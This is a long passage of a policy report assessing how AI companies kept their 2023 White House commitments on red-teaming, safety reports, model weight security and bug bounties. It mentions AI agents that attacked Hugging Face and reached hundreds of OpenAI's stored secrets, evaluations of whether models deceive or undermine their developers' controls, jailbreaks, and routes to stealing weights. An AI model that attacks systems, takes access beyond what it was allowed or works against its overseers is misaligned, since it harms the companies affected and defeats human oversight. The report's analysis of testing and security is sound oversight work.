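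Evidence about the other signatories is scarcer. People of Color in Tech reports that several technology companies confirmed after Trump's election that their AI commitments had not changed, but it does not name the companies.

By the summer of 2026, the new laws had begun to change how Anthropic described its obligations. The hub's July 2026 version separates the company's Frontier Compliance Framework, written to satisfy SB 53 and other regulations, from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic still calls the latter voluntary, and it may go further than the law. The company evidently does not think these laws make its voluntary policies redundant.

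Legal requirements seem to be replacing the voluntary commitment to mark AI-made content. In August 2025 Anthropic, whose models did not generate images, said it was working with industry and academia to keep up with watermarking technology. A year later it said it was "preparing for compliance with applicable laws by the relevant legal deadlines".

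## Red-teaming and publishing the results

Red-teaming happens out of public view, and outsiders learn about it mostly from the reports that companies publish on their models. It therefore makes sense to judge the promises to test and to publish together.

To keep both commitments, a company had to have its own staff and independent experts test for all five listed subjects, then report the results for every significant new model within scope.

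If a model card describes tests for biological weapons and hacking but does not mention self-replication, a reader can't tell whether the company skipped the self-replication test, neglecting the first promise, or ran it and left out the result, neglecting the second. The second promise allows the omission if publishing the result would have been irresponsible.

### The record up to January 2025

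Wang and colleagues found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had shown that they red-teamed in every listed risk area by the end of 2024. A zero on this question means little for the eight September companies, which could skip subjects not relevant to a model. A zero counts more against Amazon, Google, Inflection, Meta and Microsoft, though it shows only that public evidence was missing. OpenAI lost two points on reporting because it had not adequately described its flagship model's limitations or appropriate uses.

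Meta also admitted to Transformer that it had tested for autonomous cyberattacks but not specifically for self-replication. Its defence has some force, since a model that can't break into a computer will struggle to copy itself onto one without permission. But ARC's tests of GPT-4 had also covered earning money and setting up a model on a new server, neither of which requires hacking. Meta's tests could therefore miss a model that copied itself onto servers it had paid for. For Microsoft, the only evidence is that nobody found a self-replication test.

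The best-documented complaint from this period concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. According to a Washington Post investigation, reprinted in the Sun Journal, OpenAI's staff compressed the tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. The release was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. One of the three anonymous sources said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe.

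A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also anonymous, said the team had rehearsed for weeks and lined up human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April, company leaders had agreed that if the results were alarming, they would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. The team member thought a week had been long enough to complete the tests, but conceded that this was "not the best way to do it". A spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners. She said that, to comply with the White House commitments, the company had run extensive internal and external tests and held back some multimedia features.

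This account doesn't show that OpenAI broke its promise. The July text sets no minimum time for testing, and both sides agree that the tests took place. The fallback plan went beyond what the promise required. The stronger criticism is that the promise allows a company to give testers only a week, which leaves little time to follow up a surprising result.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

The clearest case after January 2025 is Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. Google said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, called this an apparent violation of the 2023 commitments. Google had little room to disagree, because a model that is ahead of every rival falls within the July scope clause on either reading of "current".

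Google published its safety information in stages. The dates below come from Nolan and Kahn, TIME, and the campaign group PauseAI's timeline in *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*.

| Date in 2025 | What Google did |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Released the model as "experimental", with no safety report |
| 2 April | Told Fortune that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" |
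| 3 April | Told TechCrunch that there was no report because the release was experimental |
| 16 April | Published a short model card with a brief section on safety tests |
| 28 April | Published a 17-page version with detailed evaluations, which mentioned outside testers but did not name them |
| June | Published a longer technical report, still without naming the testers |
| 29 August | Named several outside testers to TIME |

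The "experimental" label was a poor excuse, because the promise covers public releases and within days Google had offered the model to all its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions. Google published no report on the model for 22 days after its release. By 28 April, 34 days after the release, it had published much of what the promise requires, including a finding that the model had made significant but not yet dangerous progress in areas such as hacking. Since the July text does not say how soon after a release the report must appear, it is fairer to say that Google was late than that it broke the promise.

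The delay also raised doubts about the testing. In Kahn and Nolan (2025), *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, offered two explanations for the thin first card. Google might have released the model before finishing its tests, which would be a failure of red-teaming. Or it might have finished them and adopted a policy of withholding results until the model left its preview stage, which would be a failure of reporting.

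Google said it had evaluated the model internally before release, but later told TIME that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, received it only after 25 March. Google also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as outside testers, but did not make clear when they started. If they too began after the release, Google launched its most capable model before any independent expert had tested it. There is no public evidence that outsiders tested the model before its release, though they may have done so.

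On 29 August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of a "breach of trust" in PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the head of Google DeepMind. They cited the Seoul commitments of May 2024, not the White House commitments. Under the Seoul text, companies must explain whether and how outsiders, including governments, take part in assessing their models' risks. Google had declined to tell reporters whether the British institute was involved.

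This charge is stronger than the complaint about the delay, because the Seoul text specifically requires an explanation and Google withheld one for five months. PauseAI's background paper similarly accused Google of violating only the spirit of the testing commitment but explicitly violating the one on outside involvement.

Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that its models went through "rigorous safety checks" by the British institute and others (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The reply does not establish whether outsiders tested the model in time. The parliamentarians asked Google to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, to set a timetable for safety reports and to name its testers. The first two requests would also close gaps in the 2023 text.

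Google said in April that it would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". Bankston worried that this would leave out versions adapted for coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the model they are based on. The July promise requires a report on every significant new release within scope, so a powerful specialized version might need its own.

### Other late and missing reports

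In February 2025 OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that carries out online research, and, like Google, published the safety report 22 days later. That April it released GPT-4.1 and said it would not publish a safety report because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini beat it on many benchmarks.

GPT-4.1 is a real example of the later budget model in the table of scope clauses above. If the threshold is fixed at its July 2023 level, GPT-4.1 is almost certainly within scope, since OpenAI advertised it as more capable than GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4. OpenAI's defence works only if the threshold moves, which is the weaker reading. GPT-4o's evaluation had found some risks below OpenAI's threshold for withholding a model, and without a report on GPT-4.1, outsiders could not check whether the more capable model had crossed that threshold.

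OpenAI did publish a report promptly for o3 and o4-mini, but TechBriefly (2025) relayed complaints from unnamed testers that they had less than a week to examine o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. They also said that some of GPT-4's worrying abilities were discovered only after two months. This account is second-hand and its sources are anonymous, so it deserves less weight than the GPT-4o story, in which OpenAI confirmed the one-week period.

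But access to the model had improved since ARC's tests of GPT-4. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with AI risks, OpenAI said that outside assessors had received early versions of o3 and the final candidates for launch. The two accounts are compatible, because a company can give testers the right model but too little time to test it.

Meta's model card for Llama 4, released in April 2025, was about as short and sparse as Google's first card, according to Kahn and Nolan, and safety researchers criticized it too. A sparse card matters more when the developer publishes the model's weights, because the developer can't withdraw the model if someone later finds a danger. In their coverage, neither Fortune nor TIME accused Microsoft or Amazon of missing or late reports. This is weak evidence in the companies' favour, because the reporters were writing mainly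 about a few prominent releases.

Companies therefore reported less reliably in early 2025 than Ben Buchanan's praise the previous September suggested. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute blamed growing pressure to be first and best, and Nolan and Kahn also pointed to the Trump administration's lighter approach to regulation. The revocation of Biden's order is unlikely to be the main cause, because the order never required companies to publish anything and OpenAI rushed the tests of GPT-4o while the order was in force.

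### From government testers to outside groups

The 2024 agreements with the US AI Safety Institute gave OpenAI and Anthropic a regular way to have government experts test their models. TechRadar's *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government* reported that Sam Altman had promised the institute early access to OpenAI's next major model. Anthropic also had the British institute test a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch. The company told Miller that the British experts shared their results with their American counterparts.

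This testing apparently continued after the change of president, because OpenAI named both governments' institutes among its outside testers in the 2025 survey. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its work drew criticism in an April 2026 article on OpenAI's latest model, *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

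Two months later the government went beyond testing and asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners before any wider release, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). No earlier administration had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The request came closer to controlling a release than anything in the 2023 promises or Biden's order.

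Private groups were also gaining access. The most prominent is METR, a non-profit that began as the ARC team that tested GPT-4. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' intentions. The companies let METR study the most capable models they were using internally and read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Meta's participation is notable because the company had admitted less than two years earlier that it ran no specific test for self-replication.

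That June, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR the final version and another with its safeguards removed, access that ARC had lacked in 2023. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its findings before publication, so readers could not rule out that the company had softened them.

### Evaluators inside the companies

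In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic made the pledge first, in an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. OpenAI's Sam Altman followed on 12 September, after details emerged of how OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That month both companies also signed the White House accord, which includes a promise to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

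Anthropic again moved first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun work. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators could examine this material and report their conclusions publicly. OpenAI announced its own arrangements a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, naming Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

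The terms differ considerably. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, is the source for METR's terms at Anthropic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* are the main sources for the others.

| Evaluator | Subject | Access | Limits on publication |
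|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk teams | Anthropic cannot veto a report but can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their developers' controls | Six people for four months, with limits on which employees they can talk to | OpenAI may request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
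| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks with a handful of models; OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access | OpenAI may request redactions; Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Of the other two assessors at OpenAI, METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful results. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models as they train, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, wrote that this looked a lot like contract work, though he welcomed it.

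Transluce said its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, made the same complaint about the whole programme in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees, who can tell an evaluator what to look for.

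Apollo's terms with OpenAI show how restrictive the rules can be. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the evaluators, the evaluators must tell the company before discussing anything of substance. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. An engineer who wanted to warn Apollo privately that OpenAI had ignored a failed test might therefore hesitate to speak, and Apollo might be unable to publish the warning.

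OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments existed yet, that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen the arrangements. Standards are indeed lacking, as Anthropic had acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), but that doesn't explain why OpenAI offered less than Altman had promised two months earlier.

Even so, Apollo and Transluce have gained the valuable right to tell the public how OpenAI's restrictions affected their conclusions, including when OpenAI refuses to confirm an employee's statement or denies a request for access. The public can now at least learn that something was redacted, whereas under the June agreement all of METR's findings needed OpenAI's approval.

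METR's first big report on Anthropic since the October announcement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, although its October description had limited redactions to narrow categories.

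METR listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know how much is missing, but they still have to trust METR's judgement of the missing evidence. That is better than trusting Anthropic's account of itself, but not as good as evidence that another expert could check. METR's report on the four companies earlier that year had much less redacted, with no important redactions beyond those it noted in the text.

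These arrangements go far beyond the 2023 promise in some ways, since it covered only public releases and let a company keep outsiders away from its training and internal use of models. But they also leave out some of what the promise covered. OpenAI's four assessors are concentrating on whether models deceive or work against people, not on biological weapons or bias, so their reports could not show that OpenAI had kept the whole red-teaming promise. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks.

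### Why testing grew

The 2023 promise probably explains little of this growth. OpenAI had brought in outside testers before making it, and the promise did not give testers access to unreleased models or a right to publish. It mattered more as a standard that companies and critics could cite. OpenAI cited it when defending the tests of GPT-4o, and critics used it to press Google for a report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had already said that a report was coming, so it is unclear whether the critics changed anything.

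Later laws have done more for reporting than for outside testing. Under California's SB 53, a reporting delay like Google's 22 days could now break the law. But neither SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act requires companies to give outside testers laptops and office space, as Anthropic has done for METR.

The companies' own interests fit the timing better. OpenAI had argued in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments guard against blind spots and build trust. Both benefits became more valuable in 2026, after AI agents attacked real companies and the government asked OpenAI to hold back a model. Rivalry also helped, since Altman made his pledge after Anthropic made one. Mowshowitz observed that nobody forced OpenAI to admit the evaluators, though he thought it plausible that the company was carrying out its promise under the September accord.

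The same interests can also lead a company to rush testing, as when OpenAI squeezed the evaluation of GPT-4o into a week to meet a launch date. Until a law guarantees evaluators access, a company can let it lapse. Transluce's six weeks began in early December 2026. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

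## Protecting model weights

A company can test a model carefully and still lose control of it if someone steals the weights. The thief can run the model on other computers, where the developer can't withdraw it or block dangerous requests, and can train the model further until it stops refusing such requests.

Stealing weights is also far cheaper than making them. RAND (2024), a non-profit research organisation, cites reports that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who has the weights can run such a model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). A thief would also need to know the architecture, which is how the model's parts are arranged, but might be able to infer it from the weights. In VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, Sella Nevo, one of the RAND researchers,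 was less worried about existing models than about those that might matter to national security within two years.

The signatories promised to limit access to unreleased model weights, run an insider threat programme and keep the weights in an "appropriately secure environment", but they did not say which attackers that environment has to keep out.

### From amateur thieves to state agencies

For its report *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. It identified 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing an employee, and sorted the defences into five security levels by the kind of attacker each level should stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

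| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets at random | Staff get only the access they need; logins require a second proof of identity |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights stay on servers, never on laptops; outsiders review the security |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and company insiders | An insider threat programme; software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them hard |
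| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; secure processing while the weights are in use |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for weights in production use |

The three parts of the promise correspond to different levels. Limiting access to those who need it is a level 1 measure, an insider threat programme first appears at level 3, and the secure environment could be at any level. A company could restrict access to twenty engineers, let them all keep the weights on their laptops, and claim to have kept the first part of the promise while failing level 2.

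That example is plausible. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the research organisation FAR.AI's website, said that AI developers sometimes still stored weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expected this to become less common.

Level 3 on RAND's scale is the most natural minimum for "appropriately secure", because the companies specifically promised to guard against insiders and RAND's first two levels don't. Level 1 seems too low, since it stops only trivial attacks. The phrase can't have meant level 5 in 2023, because RAND judged even in 2024 that no company could yet reach it. But the text doesn't mention levels, and it ties the insider threat programme to whatever protection a company gives its other secrets, so a company at level 2 could still argue that it had kept its promise.

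Besides costing more, moving up the levels can make legitimate work harder. One level 4 measure limits how fast data can leave the system, which slows theft because a frontier model's weights can reach terabytes. Over an ordinary data centre connection of 10 gigabits per second, a thief could copy two terabytes of weights, or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, in about 27 minutes. If the hardware allowed only 10 megabits per second out of the system, the same theft would take more than 18 days, giving the security team far longer to notice. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits were extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought they were ineffective and a serious obstacle to legitimate work.

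The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unrealistic. The promise also leaves the number open, because each company decides whose job requires access.

### What companies had shown by the end of 2024

Wang and colleagues turned each part of the promise into one yes-or-no question. Only five companies scored any points for evidence of what they were doing.

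| Company | Secure environment | Insider threat programme | Limited access | Points out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | 1 |
| Google | No | No | Yes | 1 |

According to the study's text, the other eleven companies scored zero and nobody got full marks. If so, the higher of the study's two averages for this promise, 17% and 22.9%, can't be right. With eleven zeros and five companies at two-thirds at most, the highest possible average is:

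(5 × 2/3 + 11 × 0) / 16 ≈ 20.8%

The five companies earned 8 of a possible 48 points, or about 17%. The 22.9% figure, 11 of 48, includes three points that only the score table gives Palantir. The researchers awarded those points by default because, as far as they knew, Palantir did not develop frontier models. The 17% figure is therefore a better measure of what companies had shown about their security. Removing Palantir's three points lowers the study's overall average from 53.3% to 52.7%.

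Some of the companies that scored zero came close to earning credit. Cohere said it limited access to its cloud infrastructure, and Inflection said it limited access to its data and code, but neither mentioned weights. IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce sold relevant security services to customers but did not clearly say they used those services to protect their own models. Meta said it intended to set up insider threat detection but published no evidence that it had done so.

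The scoring also seems uneven. Anthropic lost a point because its policy discussed access controls without saying that they covered weights. Google got the same point for limiting access to staff with a business need, though the researchers' note on that score doesn't mention weights either. The difference between one point and two is therefore weak evidence of which company's weights were harder to steal. OpenAI would probably have got all three points with the insider threat programme it described to the OECD in 2025.

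### Companies that publish their weights

RAND's report excludes openly released models because there is no point in guarding a file that anyone can download. The July commitment covers only unreleased weights, presumably for the same reason.

This makes several of the zeros hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues judged Meta, IBM and Nvidia on their flagship models, Llama 3.3, Granite 3.0 and Nemotron-4-340B, whose weights the companies had already published. Those weights no longer needed protection from theft, though a reader might still want to know how the companies had protected them before release, or how they protected other models they kept private.

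Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 addressed whether to release a model's weights, which the 2023 commitments had left open. Meta said it would not release a model it judged to be high-risk and would give only a core research team access to it. If Meta follows that policy, weight security will matter most for the models it withholds, and a company used to releasing its weights will have to guard some of them very closely.

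The promise also fits poorly with companies that mainly build on other firms' models. Wang and colleagues thought it made little sense for them and recommended writing commitments for particular roles in the supply chain. Their scoring of Palantir shows the difficulty, because full marks suggest strong security and a zero suggests neglect, when "not applicable" would have been more accurate. But a company that runs another firm's private model on its own servers may still hold a copy worth stealing, so any exemption should depend on whether the company holds unreleased weights, not whether it trained them.

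### Whether disclosure helps thieves

Companies have a reasonable excuse for saying little about security. A foreign intelligence service could use a public list of who can access the weights to decide whom to bribe, and a hacker could use a description of the monitoring software to avoid detection. RAND accepts that developers can't responsibly share everything.

But the excuse doesn't justify silence on all three parts of the promise, since at least one company had published enough on each part to earn the point. Anthropic, for instance, had said it was introducing controls that require two people to approve access, and OpenAI had described the service it uses to manage permissions. Other companies could presumably publish as much without giving a thief much help.

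RAND's recommended tests suggest how an auditor could check the rest. At level 3, an elite outside team gets access to a company's designs and code and tests its defences against insiders. At level 4, testers also try to get the weights out. A company could divide the information along these lines:

| Part of the promise | Reasonably safe to publish | For an auditor to check |
|---|---|---|
| Limited access | Roughly how many people have access, and whether copying the weights takes two people | Each person's access against their job, and the log of recent use |
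| Insider threat programme | That it exists, and whether it covers contractors | Whether it notices a staged theft by a cooperating employee |
| Secure environment | The kind of attacker it should stop, and whether any weights are on laptops | An inventory of copies, and an attempt to smuggle out a dummy file of the same size |

The auditor could then publish a short conclusion, such as "meets level 3 except for two measures, which the company has agreed to fix by June", without naming the measures. The public would learn much more from that than from a company's statement that an audit had taken place.

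Publishing and auditing both still present problems. A company that admitted a single engineer could copy its weights would be advertising a weakness. If most companies published, though, those that didn't would start to look as if they had the same weakness. The auditor would also become a target, since RAND counts vendors with access to information among the routes attackers can use. A company could reduce that risk by having auditors work on its premises and take nothing away. Neither problem is a good reason for a company to keep secret whether it has an insider threat programme.

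### Security standards in 2025 and 2026

After making the commitments, the larger developers began to link security to what their models could do. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 used RAND's security levels directly, recommending roughly level 2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction, level 3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and level 4 for models that could automate that research. The recommendations were for the whole field, and Google argued that they would do much less good if only some developers followed them.

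Anthropic uses its own security scale, and its ASL-3 standard is different from RAND's level 3. It adopted ASL-3, a stricter standard than it had used before, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The new measures included limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Days before the release, Anthropic had amended its policy so that ASL-3 no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. The amendment narrowed the standard on insider threats, which the 2023 promise singles out. It didn't break the promise, which requires a programme to detect insider threats but doesn't require that programme to stop the most sophisticated insiders.

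OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework of April 2025 also required stronger security for models with "High" capabilities. That July the Financial Times reported that the company had limited which employees could know about sensitive projects, put fingerprint scanners on some rooms and blocked internet connections by default. These steps fit the first and third parts of the promise well. OpenAI seems to have acted out of fear of industrial espionage, particularly from China, and it would have had that fear without the promise.

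Anthropic's chief executive gave the clearest acknowledgement that existing security was not good enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, according to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). It was mainly to give Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend) and the security of the weights. Amodei wrote that the next generation required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". He also said that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, had prompted the decision.

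The 2023 text doesn't require a company to delay training because its security isn't ready, so this went well beyond the promise. Amodei's statement isn't evidence that Anthropic had broken the promise, because security can be appropriate for one model and too weak for a more capable successor. In the passage, Amodei did not say what Anthropic would change or how anyone would know when the changes were complete.

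Four days after the essay, the Financial Times reported on security reviews of Anthropic and OpenAI. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who said both companies were at or just below RAND's level 3. *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) has the same wording, but *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both companies below level 3.

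The difference matters because protection against insiders begins at level 3. A company just below that level might have a good insider threat programme and fall short on something else, or its weakness might be insiders, and the reports don't show which. RAND also warned that its levels were not a complete standard, so two competent reviewers could rate the same company differently. Still, the reports are the best public evidence on how well the weights are protected, and apparently two of the three companies that scored highest in 2024 could not count on keeping out a capable government.

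### Thefts, leaks and other losses

There appears to be no publicly confirmed theft of a signatory's unreleased weights since July 2023. RAND counted one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time was permanently leaked. It cites Meta's LLaMA, which leaked in March 2023 after Meta had shared it with selected researchers, and a Mistral model, which leaked in January 2024. Neither leak broke the White House commitment, because Meta's came four months before it and Mistral never signed.

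A security failure at OpenAI in 2026 came closer to exposing model weights. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026), the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face also got into OpenAI's systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets (usually passwords and digital keys). There is no public evidence that the agents reached any weights, but RAND describes stolen keys as one route to them. The episode also exposed a gap in the promise, because companies usually design insider threat programmes to catch employees and contractors, and an AI agent working inside a company's network can have similar access.

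Rivals can also copy much of a model's ability without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. RAND includes distillation among its 38 methods of attack. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of using millions of requests to distill Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The 2023 promise covers access to the weights, so a company could keep it fully and still lose some of the weights' value through distillation.

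The same is true of research methods. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a valuable training technique can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen, whereas weights are a very large file that a company can keep in secure storage. The G7 code's security measures also cover algorithms, but the White House text doesn't.

Outsiders still can't verify most of what the signatories promised about weights. They don't know how many people at each company can copy the weights, whether the insider threat programmes have ever caught anyone, or whether most of the companies that scored zero have such a programme. The answers that developers gave the Commerce Department under Executive Order 14110 are confidential. More large developers should disclose their measures under California's SB 53, but these disclosures don't prove that the measures work.

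The lack of a confirmed theft is also weak evidence of good security. RAND notes that the most persistent attackers usually go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said most of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. A company could therefore truthfully say it knew of no theft when a foreign agency already had a copy of its model.

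## Rewarding outsiders who report flaws

Outsiders can check this promise more easily than the one on model weights, because a company that wants them to report flaws has to tell them it will pay. It is harder to tell which flaws the companies promised to pay for.

### How reporting works in ordinary software

A researcher who finds a security flaw in ordinary software reports it privately to the company, which reproduces the flaw and writes a patch. The researcher keeps the details secret for an agreed period and may then publish them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) puts the usual period at 90 days. The deadline gives the company time to fix the flaw and a reason not to delay. If the company runs a bug bounty, it also pays the researcher, usually more for a more serious flaw.

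AI models don't fit this process well. If someone talks a chatbot into explaining how to make a poison, there may be no faulty line of code to patch. The company can retrain the model or add a filter, but either might make the chatbot refuse harmless questions, and a differently worded request might still succeed. OpenAI excluded such reports from its first bounty for this reason, saying in a statement quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* that model safety issues are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* similarly distinguish a security loophole, which needs a fix, from a risk of abuse, which is often inherent in a useful feature.

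A model may misbehave on one attempt and not on the next, so the company may struggle to reproduce a reported problem. Some evidence is illegal even to possess, such as sexual images of children made with an image generator. If the same weakness affects several companies' models, a private report to one company leaves the others exposed.

### How the companies kept the promise

The July text let companies add their AI systems to an existing bug bounty, so some had little left to do. OpenAI had opened its bounty in April 2023, three months before the announcement. The program paid for reports of security holes in ChatGPT and sent reports of unsafe model behaviour to a separate form. OpenAI could therefore argue that it was already keeping the promise when it made it.

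In mid-2024 the website Transformer reported that OpenAI's bounty still excluded problems with its models. Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards. Zach Stein-Perlman, the independent researcher it consulted, counted OpenAI's exclusion as a failure to meet the commitment. But he also said that a bounty excluding many model issues "arguably complies" because the commitment's wording was so vague, and this second judgement fits the text better.

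Google's October 2023 criteria sensibly offered no reward for getting a chatbot to give a harmful answer that was already available online (Google, 2023), since repeating a public web page adds little danger. Excluding all jailbreaks is harder to defend, because a jailbreak might get a chatbot to give harmful help that nobody could find by searching.

Wang and colleagues gave the sixteen signatories an average of 34.4% for this promise; only weight security averaged lower. They asked whether each company had set up a bounty, contest or prize, and whether it had added AI systems to an existing bounty.

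| Points out of 2 | Companies |
|---|---|
| 2 | Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| 1 | Adobe, Amazon, Google, Inflection, Meta |
| 0 | Apple, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI |

The 34.4% average is 11 points out of a possible 32. But the promise joins the two actions with "or", so a company needed to take only one. Inflection, for instance, started a closed pilot bounty but lost the other point because it had no older bounty to extend. If either action is enough, half the signatories had shown that they kept the promise, and the average is too harsh.

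The researchers appear to have given OpenAI its two points for the wrong reason. They credited the company with expanding its bounty to include model issues, citing a 2023 OpenAI page, but that claim conflicts with OpenAI's statement that year and Transformer's later finding. OpenAI still deserved credit under the promise because its bounty covered ChatGPT.

A zero here is stronger evidence of inaction than a zero for weight security, because a company has little reason to hide that it pays for reports, but it doesn't prove that the company broke its commitment. Cohere ran an invitation-only bounty but published too little about it to earn a point. Salesforce had a bounty but did not say whether it covered the company's AI systems. Apple had extended its bounty to the servers that process AI requests, but the researchers did not count this as covering AI systems.

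### The case for a safe harbour

Even a generous bounty may not attract researchers who fear that the company will ban or sue them. In March 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and 21 colleagues pointed out that leading AI companies' terms of service prohibited much of the testing that safety research requires. They knew of account suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended one artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing works, and the artist spent hundreds of dollars replacing the accounts.

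The researchers withheld most of the other cases to protect people's anonymity. They also acknowledged that their sample was skewed. It came from informal discussions among people who had gone ahead with such research, so it left out anyone too worried to start. That makes it hard to say how common the problem was, though it could be worse than the sample suggests.

The legal danger comes mainly from two American laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorization, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets them sue people who bypass technical protections on copyrighted works. Companies had used such laws against security researchers. The group's example from generative AI is less direct. OpenAI, defending a copyright suit, alleged that the New York Times had hacked ChatGPT to gather its evidence. The newspaper was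 seeking damages rather than reporting a flaw, but the allegation might still worry a cautious university laboratory.

The group asked companies for two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue anyone who tested its systems in good faith and followed its disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to suspend these testers' accounts, and would restore any it suspended by mistake. Both would cover testing for unsafe model behaviour as well as for security holes.

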